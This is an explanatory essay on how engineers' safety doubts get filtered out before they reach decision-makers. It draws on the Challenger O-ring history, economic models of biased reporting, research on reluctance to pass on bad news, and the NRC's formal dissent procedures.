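# Internal dissent and the flow of bad news in technical organisations

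## How engineers' doubts fail to reach the people who decide

Internal dissent occurs when someone working on a technical or safety decision objects to it inside the organisation. It matters most where the product can kill people, because the engineers who build and test it often see a fault before anyone with the power to stop work does. Inquiries into accidents in spaceflight and other fields have found that somebody inside the organisation had worried about the fault beforehand. Companies building advanced AI now have to work out how to get such doubts to the people in charge.

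Dissent can be as informal as a remark in a corridor. It becomes a written objection when the engineer puts it on paper, with reasons, and the organisation keeps it on file. A recorded rejection is a decision-maker's written and signed refusal, with reasons, to follow an objection or a recommendation. Independent review is the examination of a design or decision by people who did not make it and do not gain from its approval. Safety culture is a looser term for the habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as a schedule.

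Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, often outside the organisation. People often confuse it with dissent, but the typical cases differ largely in timing. An engineer who raises a doubt before a launch is making a forecast that may be wrong and that they usually cannot prove, and acting on it costs money now. Whistleblowers typically complain after harm has occurred, when everyone can see the event and the argument is mostly about who is to blame. A hotline that works well for such complaints may do little for an engineer with a hunch and incomplete data.

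### From noticing to recording

For a doubt to change a decision, someone has to notice the fault and say so, managers have to pass the doubt on, and a decision-maker has to weigh it against the reasons for going ahead. Somebody also has to record the outcome, or the next engineer who notices the same thing has to start over.

A warning can be lost at each layer of management, and the losses compound. Suppose four layers stand between the engineer and the person who decides, and each passes on a warning with probability 0.7. If the layers act independently, the warning reaches the top with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. About three warnings in four are lost, even though every manager passes on most of those they receive. At 0.9 per layer, 66% arrive. For nine in ten to arrive, each layer has to pass on about 97%. A second route through four other managers would raise the chance from 24% to 42%,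 but only if the people on the two routes don't withhold warnings for the same reasons. Managers who share a customer and a deadline will tend to withhold the same warnings.

Softening a warning does similar damage. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10, and each of four managers cuts the figure by 30% before passing it on, because the engineer tends to worry or because one test came out well. The person at the top is told the chance is about 1 in 42, although nobody has lied and each manager could defend the change. In one respect this is worse than silence. A decision-maker who has heard nothing may still ask about the risk, but one who hears that the experts looked at a concern and settled it has a reason not to.

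### The joint

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died. President Reagan appointed a commission of inquiry under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its report traces the history of one warning over nine years.

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each joint between segments, and putty protected them from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

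*An Accident Rooted in History*, the chapter on the joint in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the trouble to a test in 1977. Engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened, which loosened its grip on the rings. Thiokol doubted that this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission could find no reply to the memos, the second of which was sent two years before the first shuttle flew.

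Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Marshall did not report this at the top-level review before the next launch. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still described the seals as redundant. The Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* notes that one tracking system still showed the old classification five weeks after the Challenger accident.

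The rings were not designed to erode, but as the damage recurred, Marshall and Thiokol raised the amount they would tolerate, a habit that the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. By early 1984 they reasoned that it was safe to fly because gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%.

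NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors, at Level IV, certified their hardware to project managers at Level III. The project managers for the boosters worked at Marshall. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was responsible for Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, for Level I. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely. The briefing was 18 pages long when Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, presented it at an intermediate review. At Level I it was a single chart, which rated the risk acceptable, partly on grounds of redundancy. The longer version had also called the condition acceptable, but it had included the concern about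 temperature, which the chart left out.

In June 1985, an inspection at Thiokol found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed in flight and that the backup ring had also eroded. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem serious enough to justify not flying, but waived it for each of the next six flights. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Brian Russell of Thiokol asked for the problem to be closed in the tracking system, although his own team was still looking for a fix. When Rogers later asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Someone marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error, but because of it the final readiness reviews had no open constraint to consider.

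By then Thiokol's own engineers were alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, that the same failure in a joint between segments would bring "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". Lund set up a task force. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with it, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delay. Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix, and he told the task force so. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

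Much of the information about the O-rings did reach NASA headquarters, so filtering does not explain everything. On 19 August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every case of O-ring erosion. They described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical", but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak check and two other conditions were met. The Commission judged the history in that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The officials had the facts but weighed them badly, and the people who ran the project had given them a reassuring conclusion.

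### The night of 27 January

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. The Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* gives the participants' accounts of a teleconference at 8:45 the evening before between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers argued that cold rubber O-rings would be slow to fill the gap they were meant to seal. In bench tests the year before, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the moving metal, one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Lund presented Thiokol's recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

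The weak point in the engineers' case was the figure of 53°F, which they had chosen because it was the temperature of the coldest launch on record. No test marked it as a threshold. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes off the line.

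The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly laid out photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

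Lund explained a month later that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing. Marshall normally made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly. That night, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the motor would fail. The Commission concluded more bluntly that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

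At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah had already made their case and been overruled. The line had been muted during the break, so Hardy and the others at Marshall heard only the result and took the silence for consent. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept arguing for delay after the call and was told that it was not his concern. His doubts got no further than two Marshall managers before the launch. In February, after the accident, he described the evening to the Commission, and his testimony drew national attention.

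Those managers were Reinartz and Mulloy. A deputy at Marshall had suggested early in the evening that they alert Aldrich, and Reinartz acknowledged that he decided not to. Around 11:30 p.m. the two of them telephoned Aldrich about the ships that were to recover the boosters from rough seas, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy's reason was that the seals were a Level III matter and that Level III had resolved it. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Rogers later asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known before lift-off that Thiokol had objected, and none had. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said that with that information "we wouldn't have launched". He was speaking in hindsight, but Hardy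 had said much the same on the night about flying against a contractor's advice.

A second warning that morning lost force within a couple of hours. Ice covered the launch tower, and Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division at Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them recalled telling the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small, unquantified risk and went ahead. The Commission found that the ice did not cause the accident and that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times, in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986), quoted a complaint about people who "voted 'maybe'" and a recommendation that a decision process should make people take a stand and keep a record of it.

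Mulloy told the Commission that the previous day's testimony about that evening, and earlier remarks the media attributed to Thiokol staff, gave a picture that "at best may be misleading". Part of his case is fair. Thiokol itself had asked for the break, the engineers' data were thin, and two tests at 30°F had suggested that a ring would seal in time. The strongest evidence for the engineers would have come from comparing flights with and without ring damage, but nobody had done this. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it counted damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all fall among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 tries. Both organisations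 had the figures on file, so the failure here was in analysing the data, before there was a finding to pass on.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, asked engineers and managers for the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the report, gives estimates ranging from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Over 25 flights, the chance of at least one loss would be 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. Someone who believes the managers' estimate has little reason to delay a launch because an O-ring is cold.

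Managers and engineers were less clearly divided over the shuttle's main engines. NASA management again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 and Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman suggested that officials may have given their figure to assure the government of success and protect their funding, or may have believed it, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. He did not trace the number through the hierarchy, but three layers could produce a thousandfold gap if each improved the odds tenfold. The official figure is also uncertain. In 1996 Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times that the estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000 (*Although Safer,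 Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*).

Later work suggests that the engineers were too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme, and found that it had barely fallen over the first 25 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives that study's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. It also estimates that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. Much of the difference came from dangers that people took seriously only after the loss of the shuttles Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If managers had passed on the engineers' estimates unchanged, Moore would have heard 1 in 100. That was still far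 too low, but it might have made him ask about the joints.

### Five views of the remedy

People disagree about how to prevent such failures. Some think staff soften bad news because they benefit from doing so, and that a company has to change how it treats those who speak up and those who stay silent. Others want doubts reviewed by people who do not answer to the project, and want anyone who overrules a written objection to give reasons in writing. A third group replies that no procedure helps people who are afraid to use it, and that companies should build teams where a junior engineer can contradict a vice-president. Advocates of outside oversight argue that a company under commercial pressure cannot be trusted to hear its own bad news, and needs outsiders with the access to check and the power to act. Still others hold that safety belongs with the builders, who know the machine best,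 and that formal dissent brings delay, false alarms and an excuse for everyone else to stop worrying.

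## First view: staff soften bad news because it pays them to

An economist can explain the Challenger story by incentives, without supposing that anyone at Thiokol or Marshall was unusually timid or careless. Engineers who raise a doubt take on the trouble themselves, while most of the benefit of being right goes to the crew and the customer. Colleagues remember the delay if the doubt proves unfounded, whereas engineers who keep quiet about a real fault share the blame with everyone else who missed it. Given these incentives, it is sensible for engineers to stay silent and for managers to soften the doubts they pass on. The Commission explained Thiokol's reversal in this way, concluding that management wanted to accommodate a major customer. People who hold this view expect little from appeals to candour. They think a company that wants to hear bad news has to change what happens to people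 who report it and people who withhold it.

### What a warning is worth to the person who gives it

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a part has a serious fault. If they raise the matter and are right, they gain 10 units of whatever they care about, such as money or standing. If it is a false alarm, they lose 2. Speaking up is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, and silence is worth 0. The engineer does better to keep quiet, even though the reward for being right is five times the penalty for being wrong. If the company halves the penalty, speaking up is worth +0.1 and the engineer does so.

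On the original terms, the engineer speaks only if the chance of a fault is above one in six, or about 17%. Halving the penalty or doubling the reward would lower that threshold to about 9%, because only the ratio of the two matters. The company's threshold is likely to be far lower. If looking into a doubt costs it 1 unit and missing a real fault costs it 1,000, it should want to hear about any possible fault with a chance above 0.1%. Between 0.1% and 17%, the engineer stays quiet about doubts the company would want to hear. The shuttle engineers' rough figure of 1 in 100 for losing a vehicle is well inside that range.

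Even these terms may be too generous, because they assume somebody eventually finds out who was right. If managers delay a launch and redesign the part, the fault may never appear, and everyone can see the delay but not the accident it prevented. If half of all correct warnings go unconfirmed and colleagues count them as false alarms, speaking is worth −1.4.

The company could instead penalise engineers who know about a real fault and say nothing. In the original example, a penalty of 8 would leave the engineer indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet. To impose it, the company would have to prove what the engineer knew, which is hard without written records. The penalty would also give engineers a reason not to look too closely for faults.

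### What managers can learn from a team that wants approval

The engineer in this example either speaks or stays silent, but in practice people more often say something vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the standard explanation. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message that the receiver cannot check. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, sets out a simple version that we can read as a team reporting on its own design.

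Let the soundness of the design be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The team knows θ. Managers choose a level of trust in the design, a, and want it to match θ, so their loss is (θ − a)². The team wants managers to trust the design a little more than it deserves, perhaps because the team's bonus depends on the schedule, so its loss is (θ + b − a)². The bias b measures how far the two sides' interests differ.

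If the bias b is 0.1 and managers believe any figure the team gives them, a team with a design at 0.5 will report 0.6. Managers who expected this would subtract 0.1, the team would then add 0.2, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. A cruder report can still be informative if the team says only "sound" or "unsound", with the dividing line at t. Managers who hear "unsound" know that θ lies between 0 and t, and their best choice is the midpoint, t/2. After "sound" it is (1 + t)/2. The dividing line is stable only if a team exactly on it does not care which word it uses, so the trust that this team wants, t + b, must be halfway between the two responses. That gives t = 0.5 − 2b, or 0.3.

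A team at 0.3 would like managers to rate it at 0.4, and the managers' two possible responses, 0.15 and 0.65, are equally far from that. Every team above the line says "sound", so managers place the same trust, 0.65, in a mediocre design at 0.35 and in a nearly flawless one. A third message is possible only if the bias is below one-twelfth, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the dividing line disappears and managers learn nothing from the report.

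Wolitzky's general rule for the boundaries implies that each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.05, for example, there can be three messages, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. Reports are therefore fairly precise about bad designs and vague about good ones. A manager can take a team's admission of trouble more or less at face value, but "acceptable" covers a wide range of designs.

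The vagueness also hurts the team. With no report, the managers' average squared error is about 0.083, and the two-word report cuts it to 0.031. The team's average loss is always the managers' error plus b², so it would fall from 0.041 to 0.01 if the team could commit to telling the truth. A team that understood this might welcome someone who checked its figures.

The single chart that reached Level I of NASA's review in 1985, which rated the O-ring risk acceptable, looks like one of these coarse messages. But managers in the model know exactly how biased the team is and discount its messages accordingly, while NASA's senior managers seem to have discounted the word "acceptable" less than that. The model also leaves out evidence that the receiver can check, such as engineers' many test results. Even without checking, a team with a small bias can still do best by telling the truth when the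 facts come in a few distinct grades. Wolitzky uses an example with four possible states a quarter apart. With those states and a bias of 0.1, a team that overstated its design by a whole grade would get more trust than it wanted and do worse than if it told the truth. Managers may therefore get a more honest answer if they ask whether the ring sealed in the test than if they ask how safe the joint is.

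### Paying for effort and paying for honesty

Sobel and Crawford take the sender's bias as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a firm can unintentionally create that bias when it rewards employees for working hard at finding things out. If the firm has no objective measure of their work, it has to rely on a supervisor's opinion, and an employee whose pay depends on that opinion has a reason to agree with it. For example, if an analyst puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100 and the supervisor believes it is 1 in 100,000, a report of 1 in 3,000 might look like better work than the honest figure. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its staff honest.

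Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm has to choose between hard work and truthful reporting. In their model, a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can induce an employee to do both. Such a contract would be much harder to write for a safety engineer, because it may be years before anyone can confirm the engineer's findings.

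Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, asked what a company should pay for an early warning. In their model, an employee chooses whether to work hard on a project and partway through learns its chance of success. The boss sees neither the effort nor the chance. The employee then reports a figure for that chance, and the boss decides whether to cancel the project.

If the boss never uses the report to change how the project ends, the company doesn't have to pay extra for honesty, because pay depends only on the final result and the employee has no reason to shade the report. The boss can still use the news in other ways, for instance by licensing a rival technology in case the project fails. But cancelling the project destroys the only evidence of how hard the employee worked. An employee who got nothing after a cancellation would say that all was well and hope the project succeeded,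 so the company has to pay for the warning. That payment also reduces the penalty for poor work. In Levitt and Snyder's solution, the employee earns the most if the project succeeds, the least if it runs and fails, and an amount in between if the employee's warning led to cancellation.

Their formulas show what this can cost. Suppose an employee who doesn't work hard ends up with a project whose chance of success is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Hard work costs the employee 1 unit and has the same effect as drawing two such numbers and keeping the higher, which raises the average chance from one half to two thirds. If the boss never cancels a project, a bonus of 6 for success is just enough to justify hard work, and the company pays out 4 on average. If the boss cancels every project with less than an even chance, the bonuses have to be 12 for success and 6 for a warning,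 and the average payout rises to 8.5. Cancelling only projects with less than one chance in four reduces it to about 4.8. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the boss should commit in advance to letting some projects run even though they will probably lose money.

That advice suits a new product better than a rocket launch. When failure kills people, no gain in employees' effort can justify going ahead despite a fault that is likely to be fatal. But the intermediate wage makes sense in safety work too, and so does the concern about heavy-handed intervention. Engineers who expect head office to take over their project at the first sign of trouble have a reason to wait until the trouble is undeniable. Levitt and Snyder point to the Japanese practice of kaizen, or continuous improvement, in which workers who find a problem develop their own solution and earn credit for it. They also show that the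 boss can let the employee decide whether to cancel, at the same wages, without changing the result. Someone who gets 6 for stopping, 12 for success and nothing for failure will stop when the chance of success falls below one half. Boisjoly and Thompson had no authority to stop the launch, and nobody offered them a reward for trying.

Subordinates who might object can also influence a boss before they say anything. A chief executive whose deputies will work hard on any plan has little need to check whether the plan is good. If the deputies put little effort into plans they think unsound, the chief executive has to choose one that the evidence supports, or the plan will fail. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) looked for signs of this effect in company data. It counted senior executives as independent if they had joined the firm before the current chief executive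 took over, since such people are less likely to owe their position to the boss. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. Low profits could be the cause rather than the result, because a firm in trouble often replaces its chief executive and much of the senior team. The date when someone joined is also only a rough guide to whether they will argue, and profit does not measure safety.

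### How people treat messengers

In all these models, messengers are worse off for delivering bad news. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) ran eleven experiments to test whether this holds even for messengers who have done nothing wrong. In one, which Big Think's *"Shooting the messenger" is a real condition, explain scientists* describes, a research assistant picked the number that decided whether participants won an extra $2. People who got bad news from a random draw found the messenger relatively unlikeable, although the messenger had no control over the result. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and it went together with a mistaken belief that the messenger had meant harm. It weakened when people learned that the messenger meant well.

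The finding about surprise is discouraging for engineers. Managers who have heard for years that a part is sound will be surprised to hear that it is not, and the more bad news was filtered out of earlier reports, the more surprised they will be. But the experiments involved small sums and brief encounters, and a manager who has known an engineer for ten years may be better at judging the engineer's motives.

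People's reluctance to pass on bad news is called the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser first measured it in experiments published in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiments to exclude the influence of any history or working relationship between messenger and recipient, any connection between the messenger and the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good.

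*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment outside the laboratory. The researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card had good or bad news for the addressee, and the researchers counted how many were sent on. Strangers sent on more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Fear of a boss does not easily explain this result, because someone who posts a stranger's card has no career at stake.

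*It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a newer experiment with 309 participants, again found that people were most reluctant to pass on news when it was bad. It made no difference whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. Earlier work had suggested that messengers worry about how they look, but the newer results fitted better with a private fear of upsetting the recipient. If that is right, some engineers in the speaking-up example would still hesitate even if the company abolished the penalty for false alarms, because they would not want to upset a colleague.

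### Status reports on software projects

Research on software projects is closer to the engineer's situation, because the people who write status reports usually answer to the people who read them. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace that found bias, generally towards optimism, in more than 60% of the reports it examined. If an executive relies on reports from three projects, each with an independent 60% chance of bias, all three will be unbiased only about 6% of the time. Figures like these depend on someone's judgement of what an honest report would have said, so they are less exact than they seem.

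In 2009 Iacovou, Thompson and Smith found that selective reporting by project managers was directly affected by the executive's power, the project manager's trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated. Jang and Oh built on that study in *Effect of Senior Managers' Characteristics on Project Manager's Reporting Tendencies*, using responses from 257 project managers. An economist would expect the effect of power, since a powerful executive can do more to reward or punish. Trust fits this explanation less well. It may partly be a forecast of how the executive will use bad news, but it also resembles psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that speaking up will not bring punishment or mockery.

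Closer checking can make reporting worse. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, observed projects in which teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deceit or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive.

### Changing the terms

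The cheapest remedy is to make a false alarm less damaging to those who raise it. A company can pay for investigations from a central budget, so that they don't use the project's own money, and it can judge a warning by the evidence available at the time. An engineer who had good reasons for a warning would then get credit even if the part turned out to be sound, or if a redesign meant that nobody ever found out whether it was. This is close to Levitt and Snyder's intermediate wage.

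People who certify that something is safe should also have little to gain from approving it. Levitt and Snyder note that an employee on a flat wage has no reason to hide anything, and suggest that this may help explain why firms use weak incentives. By this reasoning, it is a bad idea to give safety reviewers launch bonuses or large shareholdings whose value depends on the next release. At AI companies, equity and non-disparagement terms can give employees even more to lose by speaking up.

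Some economists would also change the rules of argument. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui modelled how an organisation can encourage useful objections while discouraging self-serving ones. They favour balanced, logic-based rules because these change what each side can expect to gain from a dispute.

Another possibility is to give the messenger some cover. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that a little random error in the channel can leave both sender and receiver better off. In an example they take from the economist Roger Myerson, the sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That uncertainty can make communication possible where a reliable messenger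 would convey no information. Losing half the warnings would be unacceptable in a safety system, but an ombudsman who pools concerns and removes the names might provide similar cover while losing fewer of them.

Staff can game any of these rewards. If a correct warning earns 10 and a false alarm carries no penalty, staff gain by reporting every fault that has any chance of being real, and managers then struggle to find the serious warnings among the rest. An engineer could even leave a fault in place to discover it later. A company could instead score people on the accuracy of their probabilities, for example by penalising them by the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counted as 1 for a fault and 0 for none. Someone who believes the chance is 10% then does best to say 10%. But the expected penalty is 0.090 for saying 10% and only 0.096 for saying 1 in 42, the softened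 figure that reached the top in the earlier example of four managers. That difference is too small to outweigh much pressure from a boss. The company also can't calculate the score if it cancels the launch, because there is no outcome to compare with the stated chance.

A more basic objection is that many people speak up against their own interests. Ray, Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald all pressed their doubts with little prospect of reward. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* provides part of the answer by assuming that misreporting itself makes the sender worse off, and experiments suggest that many people do dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. An economist can treat conscience in the same way, as another payoff. In the example of the engineer with a 10% doubt, speaking up breaks even if the remorse from keeping quiet about a real fault is equivalent to a loss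 of 8. But nobody knows that number in advance, and it probably differs a great deal from one engineer to the next. Someone who fills it in afterwards can explain any choice an engineer makes, but a manager needs to know it beforehand to decide how large a penalty or reward to set.

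## Second view: reviewers must be independent, and objections written and answered

A company cannot know in advance whether an engineer will follow their conscience at the risk of displeasing a boss, so people who hold the second view don't want to rely on it. They want procedures that get a doubt heard no matter who raises it or what managers think of that person. They point out that engineers had the courage to object before Challenger, but the people who received Ray's memos and heard Boisjoly's arguments had no clear obligation to answer them or pass them on.

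Under the procedures these people favour, someone has to pass a written objection up the hierarchy, people outside the project have to examine it, and a named manager has to answer it with reasons. The engineer still needs the nerve to write the objection, but does not have to keep arguing with a customer late at night. Passing on bad news is also easier for the managers in between, because it looks less disloyal when a rule requires it.

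Supporters disagree about whether reviewers should also have a veto. Reviewers who can stop a project will get the blame for an accident and little credit for work that goes ahead safely, so they may block too many projects. A duty to answer objections is milder because it leaves the decision with the manager, who has to explain it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has two such procedures for its own staff, one for drafts and one for positions it has already adopted. The NRC shortened both in 2025 and 2026, but the older versions better show what supporters of this view have in mind.

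### Objecting to a draft

Before an NRC manager issues an important document, the people on a list sign to show they agree with it. A non-concurrence is a formal refusal to agree. NRC (2020), the agency's directive on non-concurrence, gave the right to refuse to the document's author, anyone on the list, and anyone who had contributed to the draft or had the job of reviewing it. They normally had to discuss the problem informally first.

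An employee who still disagreed told their supervisor and the manager due to sign the document. The employee then had about five business days to fill in the first part of a form with their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission, and any alternatives. They could also tick a box to request a written evaluation. A programme manager checked that the employee was eligible and could bring the two sides together to look for a quick settlement. The employee's supervisor had to sign the form to confirm they had read it. A supervisor who agreed with the employee could add their own objection to the same form.

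A senior executive above the manager who would sign the document decided on the objection and appointed a neutral coordinator. The coordinator agreed a summary of the issues with the employee and wrote the evaluation. The evaluation had to be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow, and if the agency changed nothing, the coordinator had to record why. The draft then went back to everyone on the list with the objection attached, and those who had already agreed could change their minds. On the night before Challenger's launch, Marshall heard only the result of Thiokol's half-hour discussion, whereas under a rule like this it would also have received the engineers' objections.

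The manager could sign the document only once the evaluation was complete, except in rare cases that required consulting the agency's director of enforcement. The NRC set no time limit for the evaluation. Managers were supposed to move the document's deadline if necessary, and they could not hold the objector responsible for the delay. This protection removed, at least on paper, one of the penalties that economists would expect to keep an engineer quiet. An employee who lost the argument still had to do any work assigned to them on the document.

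The procedure had gaps. An employee who did not tick the box had no right to a written answer. Someone who wanted to avoid a fuss could ask to come off the list, and the official copy would not show their name, although the supervisor had to warn the signer about the disagreement. The NRC also excluded contractors' staff, so an engineer in Boisjoly's position could not have used the procedure.

One staff objection to a proposed rule shows what the agency asked people to write. Its author argued, in a paper the NRC has published, that the rule would let plants rely on human actions in place of design features and barriers. Such reliance went against a 2008 policy statement in which the commissioners had asked for less of it. The author numbered the problems and gave alternatives, so anyone who rejected the objection would have had specific points to answer.

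When a document went to the commissioners, the form had to go with it. In one paper on reactor inspections, the NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide which findings are more than minor. The commissioners approved new criteria for that decision in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Commissioners who read such a paper can still side with the majority, but they know that someone on the staff disagreed.

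### Challenging an adopted position

At the NRC, a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) is a formal challenge to a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC rewrote its DPO procedure in 2004, after its inspector general and a special review panel both recommended changes, and has revised it several times since.

Under NRC (2023), the directive that the agency has since begun to replace, the process started with another form. The employee identified the disputed position and explained what was wrong with it, what might happen if the agency kept to it, and what the agency could do instead. They also rated the issue's urgency, complexity and importance for safety as high, medium or low, and could suggest people for the review panel. The NRC did not accept anonymous DPOs, but an employee who did not want to be identified could ask a manager to submit the form for them.

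If the two sides could not settle the matter informally, the agency appointed a panel of normally three people, including one from the employee's list. The chair was a senior executive or adviser, usually from another office, and could not be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No member was supposed to have authority over the employee. As far as possible, the agency also kept out anyone who had helped form the disputed position or had a conflict of interest. The panel agreed a summary of the issues with the employee, then examined records and interviewed anyone it needed to. It was supposed to ignore the employee's qualifications and motives, which are often the easiest things to attack.

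The panel's three members had some distance from the dispute, but they sent their report to a decision-maker who was normally the director of the office that had produced the disputed document. The director did not have to follow the report but had to send the employee a written decision with reasons. Leaving the decision to the head of the office under challenge is a weak point in the design. An employee could appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director or, for offices that reported directly to the commissioners, to the commissioners. Contractors' staff could file a DPO but could not appeal.

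The timetable allowed 10 business days each for screening, informal settlement and appointing the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. The total was 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and an appeal could add 92 more, including the time to file it. This procedure would be too slow to help an engineer worried about a launch the next morning, although senior managers could act at once on a DPO that seemed to involve an immediate danger.

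When a case closed, the agency put it on an internal website for staff and kept the file for 30 years. The employee could ask the agency to publish the file, but managers decided whether to release it and what to black out. The same employee could raise the issue again only with significant new information. If the agency promised changes, a manager had to set a completion date and keep the employee informed of progress.

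### Faster decisions and the end of appeals

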